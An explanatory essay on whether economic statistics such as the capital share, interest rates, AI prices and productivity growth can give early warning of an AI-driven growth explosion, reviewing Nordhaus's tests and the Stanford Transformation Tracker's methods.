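A public fund takes decades to build, so governments would benefit from an early sign that AI was about to move a large part of income from work to capital. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in ordinary economic statistics. He defined a singularity as a time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, and a rising capital share was one of his six signs.

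A rising capital share is a poor warning on its own. In the United States it has risen for more than 20 years without a growth boom, and in some models it stays flat while machines transform the economy. It is more useful alongside the price of AI and output growth.

### Why the share climbs first and growth comes late

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar assets). In his main example, the number of workers stays the same and machines improve by 10 per cent a year. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 1.25, so capital's share of income grows as machines improve.

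Better machines raise output, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raises output again. If capital earns 20 per cent of income, a 10 per cent improvement in machines raises output by 2 per cent. If the stock of machines then grows by 2 per cent too, that adds another 0.4 per cent, and so on until the total reaches 2.5 per cent. For an economy with a constant capital share and a constant workforce, the rule is:

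output growth = capital share ÷ (1 − capital share) × rate at which machines improve

Applying this rule to each stage of the example shows why growth speeds up so late.

| Capital share | Years since the start | Output growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 35 | 6.7% |
| 60% | 55 | 15% |
| 80% | 69 | 40% |

The figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the stock of machines always grows as fast as output. In Nordhaus's simulation the stock grows more slowly than output, and output growth passes 20 per cent a year only when the capital share passes 80 per cent. Wage growth also speeds up, though workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

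The capital share rises by only 0.4 to 0.8 points a year in the first 35 years. By comparison, the US labour share fell by about 1.8 points in the year to mid-2026, mostly because output prices rose faster than pay. Ordinary price movements can therefore hide or mimic the signal for years at a time.

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, as most estimates suggest, capital's share shrinks instead, and growth in output per person eventually stops, however fast the machines improve. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats those low estimates as evidence against the model before there are results for any of the six signs.

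### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus checked each sign against American data up to about 2014.

| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Output from a given quantity of inputs grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight slowdown | No |
| The capital share rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
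| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell in all three periods | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but information equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% after 1990 | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

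He also tested whether consumers were spending a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which could speed up growth. Data on 89 kinds of American consumer spending since 1929 mostly showed the opposite, though the effect on growth was tiny.

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that each would take about a century or longer to reach the level at which growth would pass 20 per cent. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in a revised version published in 2021. His conclusion covers the economy before ChatGPT. He called it tentative and suggested that others keep running the tests.

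The century-long wait depends heavily on how fast the capital share rises. The US capital share (everything outside the labour share) was 47.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. It would reach 80 per cent in about 65 years if it rose by half a point a year, or in 18 years if it rose by 1.8 points a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026. These figures are not forecasts, because a price shock can't repeat every year and automation may not proceed at a steady pace.

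Nordhaus trusted the capital-share and information-capital tests most, because they use money values and so don't depend on how well statisticians measure quality. He also thought that poor measurement could hide very little productivity growth, but his 2015 calculation contains an arithmetic mistake. Consumers spent about 2.5 per cent of GDP on information technology, and he supposed that statisticians understated its productivity growth by 10 points a year. He calculated that this would understate productivity growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points a year, but the correct figure is 0.25, about a fifth of measured productivity growth. His productivity test was therefore less reliable than he believed.

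### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Transformation Tracker, builds on Nordhaus's idea with 12 indicators, updated monthly. The Lab uses it to look for an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could move either way. The ratio might rise at first, as firms pile up computers that add little output, and fall later, as each machine produces more and more. The Lab added interest rates, energy use and two measures that follow payments through supply chains.

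| Evidence of transformation on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in output from given inputs and in energy use; both supply-chain measures |
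| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation overall. Its readings for June were the same except for the real interest rate, which was then neutral.

#### How the test works

The Lab fits a straight line to each indicator, typically using data from 1997 to 2019. For a share, it uses the logarithm of the ratio of the share to the remainder, so that the trend can't take the share past 100 per cent. Values above or below the line tend to come in runs, and the Lab estimates how long those runs last.

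It then simulates the years after 2019 many times, with as much variation as the real data showed before. The simulations also allow for uncertainty about the line itself. Importantly, the Lab centres them on the line's 2010 value, held flat from then on, instead of extending the line to the present.

Finally, it compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated ones. The indicator counts as strong evidence if its average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is at or above the 80th but below the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th.

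If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups. In July, six were in those groups. But three of the six measure software or computers in different ways, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

#### Should an old trend count as strong evidence?

The Lab centres its test on 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence even if its trend has not changed recently. Suppose a capital share has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, and 95 per cent of the simulated values are less than 2.5 points above its 2010 level. If the share keeps rising at that rate, it passes that threshold in 2018 and counts as strong evidence from the first date the Lab tests.

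The Lab chose this because it wanted an indicator with a falling trend to recover to a higher level before it counted as evidence, and because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself.

The persistence argument has some merit, since automation is the best-supported cause of the rise in the capital share since 2000. But the Lab wants to know whether something much faster has begun, and a continuing trend is weak evidence of that. Suppose the trend had an 80 per cent chance of continuing if AI changed little and a 95 per cent chance if a transformation was starting. Someone who put the probability of a transformation at 10 per cent should raise it to only about 12 per cent after seeing the trend continue.

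A stricter test would compare the share with its earlier trend. A straight line from the 1990s average to 2017, extended to late 2026, gives a US labour share of 54.0 per cent, and one from the early-2000 peak gives 52.2. The actual figure, 52.7, is between the two. The capital share is therefore high, but it has not clearly departed from its old trend, so "strong" is too generous a label.

### Following a dollar through the supply chain

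An industry can look highly automated because its suppliers employ the workers. The Lab therefore calculates a network-adjusted capital share, the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. Here is an invented example for a dollar spent on a robot.

| Cents out of the dollar | Pay | Owners of capital | Passed on to suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
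| Robot maker | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Parts makers | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Producers of materials and energy | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Whole chain | 40 | 60 | |

The robot maker's own capital share is 80 per cent, since its owners receive 40 of the 50 cents of value added. The network-adjusted share is 60 per cent, because the people who make the parts and mine the materials are also paid.

If the whole-chain figure for pay were zero, robots could make more robots, including all their parts and metal, without any human work. The stock of machines could then grow without waiting for the workforce to grow. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a blog post, uses American supply-chain data to estimate that such an economy could double in size in about a year. This assumes full automation but no other technical progress, and production concentrated in the industries that machines need most.

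The Lab follows electronics separately because chips and computers could become self-reproducing long before restaurants or schools did, and the national capital share would hardly change at first. It also follows whichever industry has the highest network-adjusted capital share.

Neither measure has risen. The capital share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest capital share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. The Lab doesn't explain the flat line in electronics. The simplest explanation is that making a chip still takes engineers, construction crews and miners, whose pay has kept up with the industry's growth. Accounting may also contribute, because gains on ordinary share options count as pay, so a rise in chipmakers' share prices raises their industry's labour share. The detailed supply-chain data are also published late and may not yet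 include profits from the latest boom.

A high network-adjusted share is easier to interpret than a high national one, but it can still mislead. If the materials producer in the example gained a monopoly and raised its prices, the share would rise without any new machines. The share could also understate what machines can do. In Restrepo's model, people can keep working for what a machine would cost even when machines could do everything, so a self-reproducing industry might still pay wages for some time.

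### False alarms, misses and delay

The capital share has already produced one long false alarm, or at least a very early one. It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year from 2000 to the early 2010s, but productivity growth fell after the mid-2000s. Markups, tariffs, housing and accounting rules can all raise published capital shares even when what machines do hasn't changed. Any of these could account for most of a rise as slow as the one in Nordhaus's model.

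Missed transformations may be more serious than false alarms, because cheap AI can do a lot of work while earning a small share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, growth speeds up but the capital share barely moves, so someone watching only the share would miss the change.

How long the signal takes to appear depends on how fast AI spreads. Bontadini and colleagues expect income shares to lag behind falling AI prices while firms reorganise. Part of the change also does not appear in the accounts of industries that rent their AI.

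A fast AI transformation would show up in the capital share, but no earlier than in other statistics. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A fall of 15 points in about four years would be twice as fast as the recent fall in the United States, but the rises in unemployment and growth would be just as easy to see.

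Britain's Industrial Revolution is a rare case in which capital's share rose before growth sped up. By Robert Allen's figures, labour's share fell for decades while output per worker was still growing slowly. A statistician at the time with modern data would have had a long warning, but the signal would have faded just as growth accelerated.

### Interest rates, AI prices and productivity

Interest rates could give an earlier warning than the capital share, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. In economists' usual formula, each extra percentage point of expected annual growth in consumption adds one or two points to the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. If investors came to expect growth of 5 per cent instead of 2, rates would rise by three to six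 points. More productive machines would also push rates up, since borrowers could afford to pay more.

The Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds, which was high in July, though not clearly outside its historical range. Interest rates can also give false alarms, because government deficits can raise them, and so can a rush to borrow for data centres that later prove unprofitable. Rates give no warning of anything investors don't foresee.

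The price of AI moves first. Bontadini and colleagues read it together with AI capital's share of income. A falling price shows that producers are getting better at making AI, and the income share helps to show how far the rest of the economy has adopted it. Adjusting for capability makes the price decline much steeper. Posted prices per token fell by 24.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, but the price of a given capability fell by 38.5 per cent.

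A price fall alone is weak evidence of change in the wider economy, because a tool can become very cheap and still do work that is in little demand. The prices of AI inputs can also rise. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, find that data-centre construction has driven up the prices of inputs such as memory chips.

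Productivity growth is the most direct of these measures, since we would hardly call a change a transformation if it never raised output from the same inputs. But it is noisy, and statisticians revise it often. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity growth was still small in mid-2026, and that the recent pickup probably came from causes that predate generative AI. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew at close to its long-run average, although growth was much faster in the third quarter alone.

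The table combines the capital share with the capability-adjusted price of AI and growth in output per hour. Each row gives the most likely explanation, but others are possible.

| Capital share | Price of AI | Growth in output per hour | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Falls | Speeds up | Machines are taking over work that limits output |
| Rises | Falls | Steady | Automation that saves little, or higher profits from another source such as oil; closest to the United States in the year to mid-2026 |
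| Rises | Rises | Speeds up | Firms want more AI than the supply of chips allows, and chip owners gain |
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Sellers of AI have gained market power |
| Steady or falls | Falls | Speeds up | AI is valuable but cheap, and people still do the work that limits output |
| Steady or falls | Falls | Steady | Firms use AI little, or for work that was not holding them back |
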